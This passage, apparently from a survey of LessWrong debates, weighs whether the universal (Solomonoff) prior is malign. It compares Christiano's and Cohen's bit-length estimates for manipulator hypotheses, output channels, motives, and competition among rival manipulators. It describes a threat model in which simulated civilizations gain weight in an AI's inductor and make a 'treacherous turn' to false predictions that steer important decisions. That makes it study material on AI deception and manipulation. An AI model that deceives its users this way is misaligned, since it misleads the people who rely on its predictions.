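Cohen's inequality is correct, and Christiano did not dispute it. But it limits the average of a logarithm, and manipulators don't need a good average. Suppose one output rule has a probability of one in a thousand and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 2^1000 others. The entropy is about 999 bits, so by Cohen's measure the manipulators' task looks hopeless. But if they always guess the most likely rule, they are right one time in a thousand, which is a penalty of only about 10 bits.

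In Cohen's example no such rule exists, because all 3^80 are equally likely. Christiano objected that these are the wrong rules to count, because none of them would read off the bits of a camera. A machine that did so would need many extra states to locate the camera in the simulated world and interpret its recording. The relevant set is every way of adding an output mechanism to a given physics. Most of these mechanisms print nonsense, and a few print something coherent. The rules in that set are far from equally likely, since some need many more states than others. Cohen accepted this last point.

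Christiano gave some figures to show what he meant, though he chose them arbitrarily. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules read a particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. An advanced civilization could produce those events and encode a message in them. For the same simulated physics, the channel it controls would then outweigh the camera's by

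2^(−600) / 2^(−1000) = 2^400,

or about 10^120. The manipulators would have 400 bits to spend on everything else their hypothesis needs, such as wanting to interfere and choosing the right inductor. If the figures were 2^(−650) for the camera and 2^(−600) for the energetic events, they would have only 50.

Most output rules are beyond anyone's control, and Christiano thought the manipulators could ignore those and target many of the others at once. He suggested arranging star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, performing experiments at unprecedented energies, sending signals out to infinity, changing the design of cameras so that more output rules would pick up what they record, and building a quadrillion of them. If a rule selects its location more or less at random, its chance of landing on the message is proportional to the number of copies, so a quadrillion copies would save about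 50 bits compared with one. If two channels conflict, the manipulators can choose between them at random, in proportion to their probability.

### The Game of Life example

Christiano's most concrete illustration uses the Game of Life. Suppose the inhabitants of an Earth-like world discover that their physics is a Game of Life grid. One of their data files consists of magnetized patches on a hard drive, which is moving through space at great speed. Each patch is an enormous, shifting arrangement of cells that represents data only because of how someone designed the drive. To read the file, a program has to follow the drive across the grid, recognize the patches and translate them into bits. A minor change to the rule that updates the cells would not be nearly enough to do this.

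Once the inhabitants know about the grid, they can store data in forms that are much easier to read. They might control a single cell so that its successive values spell out the message. That would be a huge engineering project, but the output rule is short, since it only has to specify the cell and the start time. If the world began with a small patch of filled cells on an otherwise empty grid, the inhabitants could concentrate on that patch. Rules that specify a location must get longer on average as the number of possible locations grows, so places near a natural starting point have more weight than remote ones.

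A short rule does not always give the inhabitants a usable channel. Besides a single cell, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions two channels for the Game of Life: the presence or absence of a pattern in some region, and the parity (odd or even) of the total number of cells. The parity rule is very short, but a single stray cell anywhere reverses its output, so the inhabitants would need to account for every cell in their world. Christiano similarly thought that the start of a work tape would be simple to read and probably impossible to control, and he admitted that his original post had put too much emphasis on the simplest places. L_M has to include the length of the shortest rule for a channel that the inhabitants can control, and that rule may be a good deal longer than the shortest rule for any channel.

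Christiano himself called the example unrealistic, because the Game of Life is an unlikely physics for a Turing machine to produce and is nothing like real-world physics. He offered a general challenge instead. For any plausible rule that outputs a camera's bits, he expected he could describe a simpler one whose output an advanced civilization could control.

Christiano did see two advantages for the camera: it exists earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting structures. Suppose a program looks for interesting structures and reads from one of them. It has few to choose from on the early Earth, whereas a civilization that has filled its universe may have produced 10^30 times as many. If the manipulators put their message in only one of them, they would lose about 100 bits relative to the camera. They would lose much less if they devoted a substantial share of the structures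 to the message, since the chance of being read depends on the proportion. For this reason Christiano thought the two effects were small. He described the manipulators' overall advantage at one point as huge and nearly certain, and at another as a tentative conclusion that a new consideration could overturn. The second description fits the evidence better, because the evidence consists of examples and comparisons, and nobody has counted any output rules.

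### What Cohen conceded

Later in the exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen concluded that he had been wrong to describe the inhabitants as completely ignorant. He noticed that they do know their machine's output is probably simple to describe given the world they can see. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, a rule that copies part of their world might pick it up, so the string becomes more likely to appear in the output.

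Cohen still thought their control would be extremely imprecise. Writing the string also raises the probability of simple alterations of it by nearly as much, and the inhabitants can't favour the original over the altered versions. He considered aims such as persuading the people who run the machine that virtue pays, or getting those people to run code that would recreate the inhabitants in the outside world. He thought the inhabitants might make the first very slightly more likely by rewarding virtuous neighbours, but doubted that even great intelligence would let them do much better.

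The imprecision matters less once the inductor has data. If a rule reverses the string or skips every other bit, its output almost certainly fails to match x, and updating removes it. If there were a thousand simple alterations, each as likely as the original, the manipulators would lose about 10 bits. They would lose far more if they could only send a vague message, such as a general demonstration that virtue pays, because then they could not reproduce x. But Christiano's manipulators copy the data exactly and then add their own continuation, and Cohen's concession allows for this.

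Cohen is right that the inhabitants cannot learn which output rule their machine follows, but the honest program needs a rule too. The deciding premise is therefore that the likeliest channel a civilization can control has more weight than the channel that reads the camera. Christiano wrote that his conclusion fails only if the camera's channel is the likelier of the two. His side of the comparison looks stronger, at least for data recorded without considering how a program might find them, because a cell on a grid is much easier to specify than a patch on a moving hard drive. That advantage should shrink if the inductor's users recorded their data as conspicuously as their physics allowed.

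By the end of the discussion, Cohen no longer argued that control was impossible. Instead, he held that a good guess about the channel adds to the length of the manipulator hypothesis, by about 25 bits in his last estimate. He also replaced the rival hypothesis, which had been a program that points at one camera, with a program that itself searches simulated worlds for important data streams and then predicts them without manipulation.

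## Is the observer cheaper to specify than the manipulators?

Both the intended hypothesis and the manipulators have to single out the inductor's data stream from all the streams that programs can print. The manipulators' advantage here is the anthropic update, which limits their choice to streams used to make important decisions. Cohen came to accept that choosing among important targets is efficient, but he denied that doing so requires a civilization.

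### What aiming at important decisions saves

In 2020 the LessWrong user interstice guessed that specifying the laws of physics takes only a few hundred bits, while specifying a place and time, a way of reading the data and the outcomes of past quantum events probably takes more than 10,000. Most places a hypothesis could specify are useless to everyone as sources of data. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that the universal prior allows for observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on a robot.

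Manipulators can ignore stars, dust, and planets where no one builds inductors. If one planet in a billion produces inductor builders, skipping the other planets saves about 30 bits, and skipping most of the objects and moments on the remaining planets saves more. Xu's figures, which total 30 to 40 bits, cover only the last steps, which are specifying which universal machine the inductor uses and whether its decision is important.

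In the earlier calculation, the intended hypothesis had weight w_T and the important streams had total weight g. Cohen measured the anthropic update as a reduction of −log2(g) bits. If w_T is 2^(−1000) and g is 2^(−700), both invented figures, the update removes 700 of the 1,000 bits needed to specify the intended hypothesis, and the remaining 300 specify which important stream is the intended one.

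Christiano preferred to count the remaining bits directly, as the logarithm of the number of predictions that the manipulators want to influence. He expected the count to be fairly small, and found it awkward to treat it as the difference between two enormous numbers. Cohen replied that manipulators gain nothing by targeting fewer predictions. A civilization that targets a single inductor needs no bits to specify which target it means, but it has probably chosen a different inductor from the one in question. If many civilizations each choose one target, only a small fraction choose any particular inductor, which cancels the saving in bits.

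*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that no method of prediction can beat the universal prior on every possible distribution of strings. The manipulators don't need to, because they can give up accuracy wherever good predictions would bring them no influence. Christiano's original post puts this in terms of q, the distribution of the streams that guide important decisions, weighted by importance. No other distribution can have a higher average log score on those streams than q itself, so manipulators who succeed in printing samples from q gain weight, on average, against any hypothesis that prints samples from a different distribution.

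The average is over inductors, so manipulators may still lose weight with an inductor whose decisions they underrate. The result also holds however q is produced, so a program that printed samples from q without simulating a civilization would do exactly as well.

### An honest program with the same aim

Cohen proposed a program that searches possible worlds for data streams on which someone bases an important decision, then prints streams from that set in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. Its code makes the anthropic update directly and contains no instruction to make a false prediction later.

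Let d be the total weight of the programs that do this, and let f again be the fraction of the prior that manipulators control. On the inductor's stream,

manipulators' weight = f × w_T / g

direct program's weight = d × w_T / g

ratio = f / d.

The comparison between the manipulators and the direct program no longer depends on the inductor's location or the anthropic update. In the invented example, the plain pointer takes 1,000 bits, and each of these two hypotheses takes 300 bits plus the bits needed to describe its method of choosing. If the manipulators' method takes 96 bits and the direct program's takes 30, the totals are 396 and 330. The manipulators' hypothesis is then 604 bits shorter than the plain pointer, but the manipulators still have almost no influence because the direct program is 66 bits shorter than their hypothesis.

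Christiano concluded that one side wins nearly everywhere. If the manipulators' method is shorter, they control every important prediction, since the same ratio holds for each stream. If it is longer, they can abandon most streams to concentrate on a few. With a method 7 bits longer, they could match the observer's weight on about one important stream in 128, and Christiano agreed that a larger gap would leave them with too few streams to worry about.

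Christiano had argued in his original post that no direct program could be short enough. To make the anthropic update, a program must refer to the universal prior, so it must describe a universal machine in that machine's own language. He thought that even a simple interpreter of this kind was far more complicated than the simplest worlds that can be written in the same language. Cohen answered that the manipulators face the same overhead. Advanced life can only arise where physics supports general computation, so he expected worlds that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as worlds that organize themselves into simple life.

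This reply is insufficient because a world capable of every computation still has to run the right one. Manipulators run it because they want the result, whereas Cohen needs either a world that happens to run it or a program that contains it. When Christiano asked for a candidate, Cohen said he did not know how to encode the update but presumed the encoding was short because the concept was simple. The concept is simple in English, but a program that starts from particles or cells has to recognize a decision, a predictor and a stake before it can recognize an important prediction. Interstice thought such a program would probably be hard to write briefly, and considered the prior likely to be malign for that reason.

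### Cohen's estimates

Cohen eventually gave numerical estimates for both the observer and the manipulators. He divided the manipulators' task into five parts, the last being a "treacherous turn", in which they switch to false predictions after a period of correct ones.

| What the program has to include | Estimate in bits | Range in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
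| The civilization makes a good guess at a channel | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to output the anthropically updated prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Manipulators, total** | **96** | **47–277** |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | **18–100** |

Taken at face value, the 66-bit difference between the totals gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 against the manipulators. Cohen left out the bits that any non-trivial program requires because both sides need them, so they cancel.

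These ranges are guesses. Each is Cohen's 50% interval for the estimate he would give after an hour of thinking alone and writing down his reasons, not a limit on the true value. He could be confident about what that estimate would be and still be wrong about the true value by hundreds of bits.

Even so, the two totals overlap between 47 and 100 bits, which is nearly two thirds of the direct program's range. If the manipulators' total is at its lowest and the direct program's is at its highest, the manipulators' total is 53 bits lower. In the opposite case it is 259 bits higher. Cohen added that the ranges were fairly correlated, which makes both extremes less likely. If all the figures are at the low ends of their ranges, the direct program's total is 29 bits lower, and if all are at the high ends, it is 177 bits lower.

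Cohen's figure of five bits for the treacherous turn means that one civilization in 32 makes it. He thought the other 31 would copy the data because they believed a wrong bit would end the simulation they live in. Those 31 keep predicting correctly, so by his figures honest civilizations outweigh manipulative ones by 31 to 1, even if nobody can write the direct program. Christiano instead expected most civilizations that make the effort to have some purpose of their own, and he saw no reason to separate the last two decisions. Cohen's figures for those two decisions together imply that only about one civilization in a million tries to manipulate anyone. Christiano called that surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, depending on how much the attempt requires.

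### Comparing one search with another

Christiano's main objection was that the table compares different kinds of program. The direct program searches many worlds for its target. The manipulators' program, as Cohen described it, starts with one world and works only if a civilization arises there and picks the right channel. But the universal prior also contains programs that search many worlds for something manipulators could have made. Christiano proposed replacing the first three entries, 76 bits in all, with the length of the simplest program of that kind.

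The comparison is then between searching for a data stream whose prediction would be worth influencing and searching for a pattern of any kind that an advanced civilization could produce. Christiano suggested the sequence that appears most often in a world, the record of its highest-energy experiments, or whatever is most unusual by some other measure. He found it hard to think of any search for important predictions that did not have an obviously simpler counterpart of this kind. If the pattern rarely occurs unless somebody makes it on purpose, the search also selects the civilizations that chose to interfere, which removes most of the 15 bits for that decision.

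Cohen accepted that this would save many bits. He thought a description is generally shorter when the program picks something out than when that thing arises from the world's own dynamics. He also lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. That change alone reduces the manipulators' original total to 81 bits and the direct program's lead to 51.

But he had reservations about the search. The program has to find a pattern that manipulators did engineer, not just one they could have engineered, and then read it as they intended. It needs a rule for turning a physical object into bits and, if a civilization builds many beacons, another for combining them or deciding which takes precedence. A wider category also does not always have a shorter definition. Every prime number has fewer than six factors, but primes are probably simpler to search for than numbers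 with fewer than six factors. A search for important predictions might similarly be simpler than a search for messages, even if messages are more common.

Cohen's very preliminary view was that the lengths of the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If they differ by up to 15 bits in either direction, and the search for important predictions takes 30 bits, the search for messages takes between 15 and 45. Adding Cohen's 20 bits for the two decisions, the manipulators need between 35 and 65 bits, and the direct program still wins. If the search makes the 15-bit decision unnecessary, they need between 20 and 50, and either side could win. On Cohen's own assumptions, Christiano's revision removes most of the 66-bit lead and may remove all of it.

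Christiano went further and expected his side to win easily. His examples support his claim that a program can identify the most frequent sequence in a world by counting, without any notion of a decision or of value. They don't establish that many civilizations would choose to produce the same sequence, or that the most frequent sequence in a typical world is a message rather than some repetitive physical process. A program that prints the repetitive process immediately fails to match the inductor's data, so every world in which manipulators don't control the most frequent sequence reduces their weight.

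### Knowing the inductor's language

Cohen's table omits another advantage that Christiano claimed for the manipulators. Manipulators who understand their physics can work out which universal machines make their own world short to describe, and ignore inductors that use any other machine. In Christiano's illustrative story, a civilization discovers that its physics is a 22-state Turing machine. It knows from simulating other histories that perhaps one civilization in a million builds its prior on such machines. Targeting only those civilizations saves 20 bits.

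An honest program runs on the inductor's machine but does not automatically contain a description of it. If the program searches for important inductors of every kind, only one in a million of the streams it finds belongs to a user of the right machine. It can instead include a description of the machine and search for that machine's users, but the description makes the program longer.

Interstice called this advantage the lexical update and at first thought that it cancelled out. Let U be a machine on which the inductor's world has a short description, and U′ the machine on which the inductor's prior is based. Manipulators with weight in the prior live in worlds with short descriptions on U′. They would presumably care most about other such worlds, and less about the inductor's world, whose description is short on U. Interstice reasoned that this weaker interest would, on average, offset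 the advantage they gained from knowing the language.

Christiano replied that honest programs suffer the same loss, because they too have weight according to their length on U′. The manipulators' weight on the inductor's stream is proportional to

(weight of the inductor's world on U′) × P(this inductor, given that someone uses U′ to predict).

An honest program's weight contains both of these factors and two more:

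P(someone makes important predictions, given the world) × P(they use U′, given that they make important predictions).

Interstice agreed and marked the original post as mistaken on this point. In the restated argument, the honest program gets a short subroutine that takes two machines and lists the important uses of one, ranked by their effect on worlds with short descriptions on the other. The program must still describe both U and U′. Manipulators need only the bits that make them care about worlds with short descriptions on U, since they know U′ from living in a world with a short description on U′. They save K(U′) bits, the length of the shortest description of U′ in its own language.

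The size of the manipulators' saving depends on the machine. On a machine with a command for running quoted text as code, like Python's `exec`, an honest program can refer to its own language in a few bits. It would still need instructions for recognizing that language when somebody in a simulated world uses it, but the manipulators would save much less than on a machine without the command.

This advantage is not negligible on the available estimates. Adding 25 bits, the middle of Xu's range for the choice of machine, to Cohen's 30 bits for the direct program would cut that program's lead over his revised total from 51 bits to 26. Cohen, however, accepted a summary of his position that treated the advantage as small compared with the other items.

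### A real planet and a reconstructed one

Manipulators might also dispense with broadcasting, if the program reads its data from one of Wei Dai's physical reconstructions of the inductor's planet. His comment, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes, compares the length of this hypothesis with that of the honest one. For simplicity Wei Dai assumes that both worlds are deterministic, never branch and have the same laws of physics, though they may start differently. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that prints a when given b. The two hypotheses then have these lengths:

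real planet: K(laws) + K(real world's start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet | laws and start)

copy: K(laws) + K(manipulators' world's start | laws) + K(pointer to the copy | laws and start).

The laws cancel, and the second line has no term for the civilization, its technology or its wish to interfere, because these all follow from the starting conditions and need no further description. If the starting conditions are about equally simple and the pointers about equally long, the copy has nearly the same weight as the original.

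To conclude that copies outweigh originals, Wei Dai also needs to assume that civilizations that run such simulations do not have much less total weight than civilizations at the inductor's stage. He thinks this is plausible if many civilizations at that stage go on to run such simulations, and he expects the number of copies to more than make up for the civilizations that do not. But a larger number of copies does not add weight by itself, because a program has to specify which copy it reads. The copies matter if they make up a large share of what a short pointer is likely to select. For example, if half the inhabited planets in the manipulators' world are reconstructions, a pointer to a random inhabited planet selects a reconstruction half the time.

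The reconstruction also has to be of the right planet. Wyeth at first rejected the argument for this reason, because the manipulators' pointer seemed to include the whole of the honest one. The anthropic update changed his mind, since the manipulators would only reconstruct places where somebody makes decisions. Reconstructions also cause a problem for Cohen's direct program, which searches worlds for inductors that guide important decisions. A sufficiently faithful copy contains such an inductor, so the program would find it along with the original and print whatever the copy's inductor receives after the manipulators intervene. Excluding copies would make the program longer.

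Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether the physics of the manipulators' world is longer to describe than a pointer to the real planet. He is unsure of the answer but offers a reason why the pointer cannot be much longer. Intelligent life fills the manipulators' world, so "intelligence" should have a short definition for a program that already contains that world's physics. With the definition in hand, the program can find the inductor's planet in the real world by looking for intelligence there. So, roughly,

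length of the honest pointer ≤ length of the manipulators' world + length of the instructions for recognizing intelligence from that example.

If the last term is small, the manipulators can never be far ahead, because an honest program can use their world as a dictionary. Wyeth gives no figure for that term. The inhabitants of a cellular automaton might have nothing physically in common with people who read cameras, so a rule that recognized both would have to capture something quite abstract. Cohen's program faces the same difficulty in recognizing an important decision.

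### What the manipulators' world must be like

Wyeth also lists conditions that a world must meet before its inhabitants can manipulate anyone. The world's program must be short. Intelligent life must evolve there without a description of intelligence in the program, since a program that contained one could use it to point at the inductor directly. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, a strong wish to influence other worlds, and perhaps some way to coordinate with others who have the same idea. The inductor's world must be computable, and preferably simple, because otherwise the manipulators have to run far more simulations before one matches it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about the manipulators, at least approximately.

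The argument needs only some worlds to meet all these conditions. If each of six independent conditions excluded nine worlds out of ten, the manipulators would lose about 20 bits. That loss would be decisive if the two sides were as close as Cohen's revised comparison suggests, but it would matter little if Christiano is right about the size of the manipulators' lead. Wyeth judges that even a world that meets all the conditions does not have drastically more weight than the alternatives.

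Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested one of the conditions on the list, that intelligent life probably has to evolve fairly early. A program that reads from a simulation inside the manipulators' world has to specify when that simulation takes place, and very late times may take too many bits. A program could instead wait until intelligent life appears, but then it needs a definition of intelligence, which an honest program could use as well.

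The penalty for lateness grows slowly, so life that needed a thousand times as long to reach the necessary stage would typically take only about 10 more bits to specify. Manipulators who broadcast through a channel can avoid even that penalty if a pattern they produce triggers the program. A reconstructed planet has no such signal unless its builders add one.

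## Would anyone bother to manipulate the prior?

Even if a civilization could find both a channel and a target, it might have better things to do. X4vier argued in 2018 that manipulators would need to simulate all kinds of universes to learn which ones they care about and where anyone uses an inductor for a momentous decision. In return they would get a little influence over someone else's beliefs, and they would have to compete for it with rivals who had opposite aims. X4vier thought they might well prefer to use the computing power for something they value at home, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

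The universal prior doesn't penalize hypotheses for running time, but the manipulators have to use their own computing resources for every calculation. This objection therefore succeeds only if the computation required deters nearly all civilizations from making the attempt. If the manipulator hypothesis would otherwise be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, it has to deter all but about one civilization in 10^30.

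### The price and the motive

Christiano replied that the calculations do not take very many resources in total, because manipulators can do them once and broadcast the results over many channels. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* similarly treats the effort as relatively fixed, so influence over many universes might justify it. A general study of how civilizations use inductors helps with every target, but the manipulators still need the particular data that each inductor receives. Xu concedes that the burden would grow if the use of the prior in other universes depended on precise historical details.

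Both also point out that some worlds have far more computing power than others. Christiano thought it didn't matter whether small worlds had enough for the project, as long as some inhabitants of very large worlds cared about small ones. If only the largest 1% of worlds, weighted by the prior, had enough, the manipulators would lose log2(100), or about 7 bits. He admitted that the question was complicated and that his original post had not argued for his answer.

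Another commenter asked why beings who can simulate many universes like the inductor's would want to influence the real one. The most likely answer is that simulating a universe does not give them control of the real one's resources. Influence over the inductor's universe would matter to beings who want as many people as possible to flourish, wherever those people live, even if they already control their own universe, but not to beings who care only about their own surroundings.

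In Christiano's story, a civilization whose physics is a 22-state Turing machine has a less obvious motive. Its inhabitants see nothing deep or beautiful in such machines, which look to them like a by-product of somebody's computer science. They begin to suspect that they exist mainly in the thoughts of someone reasoning about the universal prior, in a world that matters more than theirs, and they devote a small part of their resources to reaching it. In Xu's example, they might do this by getting the inductor's users to write and run a program that recreates them.

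A commenter in 2024 doubted that such a motive would be common, arguing that evolution cannot produce a desire to come into existence and that some minds would prefer that worlds like ours did not exist. Christiano's argument requires only some civilizations to have the motive, but he told Cohen that his main uncertainty was whether any sophisticated civilization would want to do this kind of thing. He thought the answer might depend on how much time the inductor has to reason, since that affects whether its predictions respond to the civilization's choices.

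Cohen thought manipulators would also hold back for fear that a wrong bit would end their simulation. To people who share this fear, a faction that wants to falsify a prediction is asking everyone else to die for a small chance of improving a world they will never see. Cohen called this suicide and expected much broader support for the faction that wanted to keep the simulation running.

Christiano considered the fear bad metaphysics. In his view, the same inhabitants exist in infinitely many machines, so a false bit would end their influence over one inductor but wouldn't change their lives. But a civilization could be afraid even if the fear is mistaken, so the fear Cohen described still reduces the number of willing manipulators by some unknown factor.

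### Acting with a probability of 1%

Christiano suggested that manipulators could decide at random whether to go ahead. If they went ahead with a probability of 1%, they would use 99% fewer resources in expectation, and their hypothesis would become only about 7 bits longer. He doubted that they would want to accept even those 7 extra bits.

Cohen objected that agents pursuing goals do not choose projects by lottery. Suppose an agent's values U are a weighted sum of two concerns, U = c1 × U1 + c2 × U2. Cohen thought Christiano was assuming that, for any action a,

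P(a, for an agent with values U) ≥ c1 / (c1 + c2) × P(a, for an agent with values U1).

Under this assumption, someone who cares one ninety-ninth as much about opera as about their family would have at least 1% of an opera fanatic's chance of leaving home to follow a touring company. In fact, such a person occasionally buys a ticket or never goes. Cohen considered the assumption implausible even if the inequality only had to hold to within a large factor.

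He also argued that a lottery reduces the expected benefit as much as the expected cost. If he won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes, he could buy them with a probability of 1% for an expected $1, but he would then have only a 1% chance of getting the shoes.

Christiano agreed that the manipulators' weight falls in proportion, but not that their influence does. Let r be the ratio of their weight to that of the intended hypothesis if they always act, and let p be the probability that they act. If these are the only two hypotheses left, the manipulators' share of the inductor's belief is

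r × p / (1 + r × p).

| Probability of acting | Share if r = 1,000 | Share if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 1/100 | 91% | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

Manipulators with a lead of 1,000 to 1 can thus use 99% fewer resources and keep nine tenths of their influence. Christiano concluded that anyone who grants them a lead of X bits but still expects the intended hypothesis to win has to explain why manipulators would refuse to act in even one world out of 2^X. With no lead, influence falls almost as fast as the resources used, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is about right. The revised estimates from his exchange with Christiano put the two sides close enough together for 7 bits to decide the matter.

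Choosing at random between two policies normally can't be worth more than the better of the two, and Cohen did not see how it could be. It can be here because the inductor adds up the weight of all the ways the random choice might turn out, so what it believes depends on the manipulators' whole policy. Suppose full control of the inductor is worth V to them, the project takes resources worth 100V, and r is 1,000. If they always act, they lose about 99V. If they never act, they get nothing. If they act with a probability of 1/1,000, they use 0.1V of resources on average and get half of the inductor's belief, worth 0.5V if value is proportional to the share, for a net gain of 0.4V.

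This works only if they keep to the policy. In the one case in a thousand where they are selected, they have to give up 100V for something worth at most V, and they would be tempted to draw again. Christiano therefore assumes that they commit to the policy early enough for the inductor to take it into account, or that their behaviour is predictable enough without a commitment. He accepted that if they cannot affect the inductor's beliefs about them, the whole project fails.

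He also said he had never meant the lottery to predict what the manipulators would do. Like random guesses about the channel, it sets a lower bound on what willing manipulators could achieve, and he expected them to do many orders of magnitude better. The bound is sound if the policy holds, but it doesn't show whether a civilization with only a slight interest in the project would act on that interest, which was Cohen's question.

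But Christiano's argument doesn't need the lottery. His original post made the simpler claim that a civilization has some appreciable chance of doing anything it has a plausible motive to do. If one civilization in a hundred cares a great deal about other worlds, the manipulator hypothesis is longer by the same 7 bits as with the lottery. Cohen's inequality concerns how one agent weighs its own goals, so it has no bearing on how much civilizations differ from one another.

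### When the manipulators rely on the same prior

In 2024, nostalgebraist raised a different doubt about the motive. The physicist Max Tegmark has speculated that every computable structure exists, perhaps with the universal prior determining how much each one counts. If so, everyone who relies on the prior or might manipulate it is inside some program, trying to work out which one. A civilization that decides to manipulate others uses scarce resources to help create a multiverse in which beings like itself get manipulated. If all civilizations reason alike, they can see that they would be better off if none of them did this, so none of them will manipulate the prior.

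In nostalgebraist's version of the story, a civilization gains nothing by being the only one to break the rule. If people cannot simulate particular worlds and can only reason about what civilizations generally do, then one civilization's behavior has no effect on their conclusions.

Manipulation is only worthwhile if the deceivers differ in some way from the deceived. A commenter discussing this with nostalgebraist suggested that the deceived might be naive. A naive agent works out which universes it is most likely to be in and acts on the answer, without checking whether someone in those universes has arranged the answer to influence the agent. Such agents might be rare, but the commenter thought that large parts of reality could be full of powerful agents that arose without learning to reason better.

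Suppose a civilization would gain G by manipulating every inductor, and a fraction s of the inductors belong to agents whose choices mirror its own. The civilization leaves those inductors alone in order to be left alone itself. Manipulating the rest gains it (1 − s) × G, so the project is worthwhile if it takes resources worth less than that. If s is 99%, the gain is still a hundredth of G. Nostalgebraist's argument rules out manipulation completely only if s is 1.

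The commenter added that manipulators would bother only with targets who could affect events on a large scale, were clever enough to consider that they might be in a simulation, and were not clever enough to ignore blackmail. Many humans might meet the last condition, since they would probably obey if they believed that simulators would otherwise punish them.

The two agreed that manipulation may well be rare, but at first gave different reasons. The commenter thought it would be rare because everyone knows the prior can be manipulated, so nobody relies on it without checking. Nostalgebraist described another stable outcome, in which everyone relies on the prior unchecked and is right to, because manipulation takes a lot of resources and nobody expects others to reason differently. The commenter accepted that this was possible. Someone deciding whether to trust an inductor would need to check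 it in the first case and could rely on it unchecked in the second, but it would be hard to tell from inside the situation which case holds.

The symmetry is also weakest in the case Christiano began with. His inductor belongs to a young civilization that has just built a camera for its AI, and his manipulators have had billions of years to study such civilizations. They know they have already survived that stage and can no longer be harmed in it. They would have a reason not to manipulate the prior only if they followed the rule they would have chosen before knowing which side they would be on. Some decision theories recommend this, but old civilizations may not all accept them.

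### Refusing to respond

Perhaps the inductor's users can remove the motive themselves. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter proposed that an agent should simply not do what simulators want. They go to the trouble of simulating the agent only if they expect it to change its behaviour as a result. If they can foresee that it won't, they have no reason to start, and the agent can conclude that it is probably not in one of their simulations. Let O be the agent's observations. The commenter's claim amounts to

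P(manipulators' simulation | O, agent ignores manipulators) = 0 < P(real world | O, agent ignores manipulators).

The figure of zero holds only if the manipulators correctly predict the refusal and have no other reason to run the simulation. The commenter also acknowledged that no one has formalized the kind of reasoning the proposal uses, in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer.

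Another commenter replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can decide what to ignore, and that this model comes from the prior. To the agent, manipulated beliefs seem like any other beliefs about the world. The commenter's example was an agent whose model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will have terrible consequences. The agent sees no simulator or demand in the model, and any suspicion that its beliefs are manipulated would also come from the prior.

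This reply seems right about the kind of manipulation that Christiano described. A threat works only on someone who knows about it, so a known policy of ignoring threats can deter people from making them. A false forecast of what a camera will record, however, works on anyone who relies on it. To ignore it, the users would have to recognize that it is false or stop relying on the inductor for important decisions. Not relying on the inductor would certainly discourage manipulators, but the users would lose what they wanted it for.

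An agent could instead discard every hypothesis on which it is in a simulation. In an earlier discussion, one participant suggested that manipulators could not influence an agent that always acted as if it were not in a simulation. But nobody knows how to define formally which programs to discard. A program that runs a cellular automaton and reads one cell is not labelled as a simulation of anything, and the intended hypothesis also simulates a universe.

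Users might also refuse to act until they have more data. Enough observations would eliminate the manipulators' influence, so if the users were willing to wait that long, manipulating the prior would be pointless. Christiano thought this would rarely help, because waiting is probably easier for the manipulators than collecting more data is for the users.

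## Would rival manipulators cancel out?

X4vier argued in 2018 that manipulation isn't worth the effort, partly because civilizations with opposing values would compete. People tend to confuse two claims about this competition. One is that it makes manipulation less worthwhile, until hardly anyone attempts it. The other is that manipulators with opposite aims push predictions in opposite directions, so their effects average out.

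### Why competition does not keep manipulators away

Christiano replied that the argument from competition is self-defeating. If hardly any civilizations manipulate the prior, a newcomer faces few rivals and can gain a great deal of influence, so it has a reason to start. If rivals have made manipulation unrewarding, they already hold much of the prior's weight, which X4vier set out to deny. Christiano accepted that returns fall as more civilizations join and that new ones eventually stop joining, but he expected this to happen only once manipulators held a large majority of the weight.

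A simple model shows what this requires. Give the intended hypothesis a weight of 1, and let R be the combined weight of the manipulators already taking part. A civilization of small weight e that joins them gets a share of roughly e / (1 + R) of the inductor's belief. If full control is worth V to it and taking part uses resources worth C, joining pays as long as

V × e / (1 + R) > C.

Civilizations keep joining until the two sides are equal, when the manipulators' share of the weight is

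R / (1 + R) = 1 − C / (V × e).

The ratio V × e / C is the return a civilization would get from manipulating the prior if nobody else did. If the ratio is ten, manipulators end up with 90% of the weight. If it is two, they end up with half, and if it is below one, nobody starts.

The model also assumes that there are enough willing civilizations. To reach 90%, together they need nine times the weight of the intended hypothesis. If they have only a thousandth of its weight, they will hold about 0.1% even if every one of them joins. Christiano's reply therefore shows that competition can't keep the prior benign, but it doesn't show that the prior is malign, and the comparison of program lengths remains open.

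The outcome also depends on what civilizations believe, as Christiano noted in passing. A civilization can't observe how many others are taking part, so it has to estimate. If most civilizations wrongly believed that the prior was already crowded with manipulators, they would stay out and the prior would remain benign. In the model, each civilization decides separately, but nostalgebraist suggested that civilizations that all reason alike could settle on staying out together.

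Competition weakens another of Christiano's arguments, that manipulators with far more weight than the intended hypothesis lose little influence by acting only some of the time. Suppose two rival groups each have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, and the second always acts. If the first group also always acts, its share is 1,000 / 2,001, or about 50%. If it acts one time in a hundred, its share falls to 10 / 1,011, or about 1%. Christiano conceded that his argument could fail if many others were trying to control the same sequence.

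### What opposed predictions add up to

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists the objection that the manipulators' influence would average out. Manipulators are unlikely to share one set of preferences, so for any decision, as many should on average push one way as the other. A commenter in 2018 had the same doubt, and found it surprising that the manipulators' departures from the honest prediction would be more than noise.

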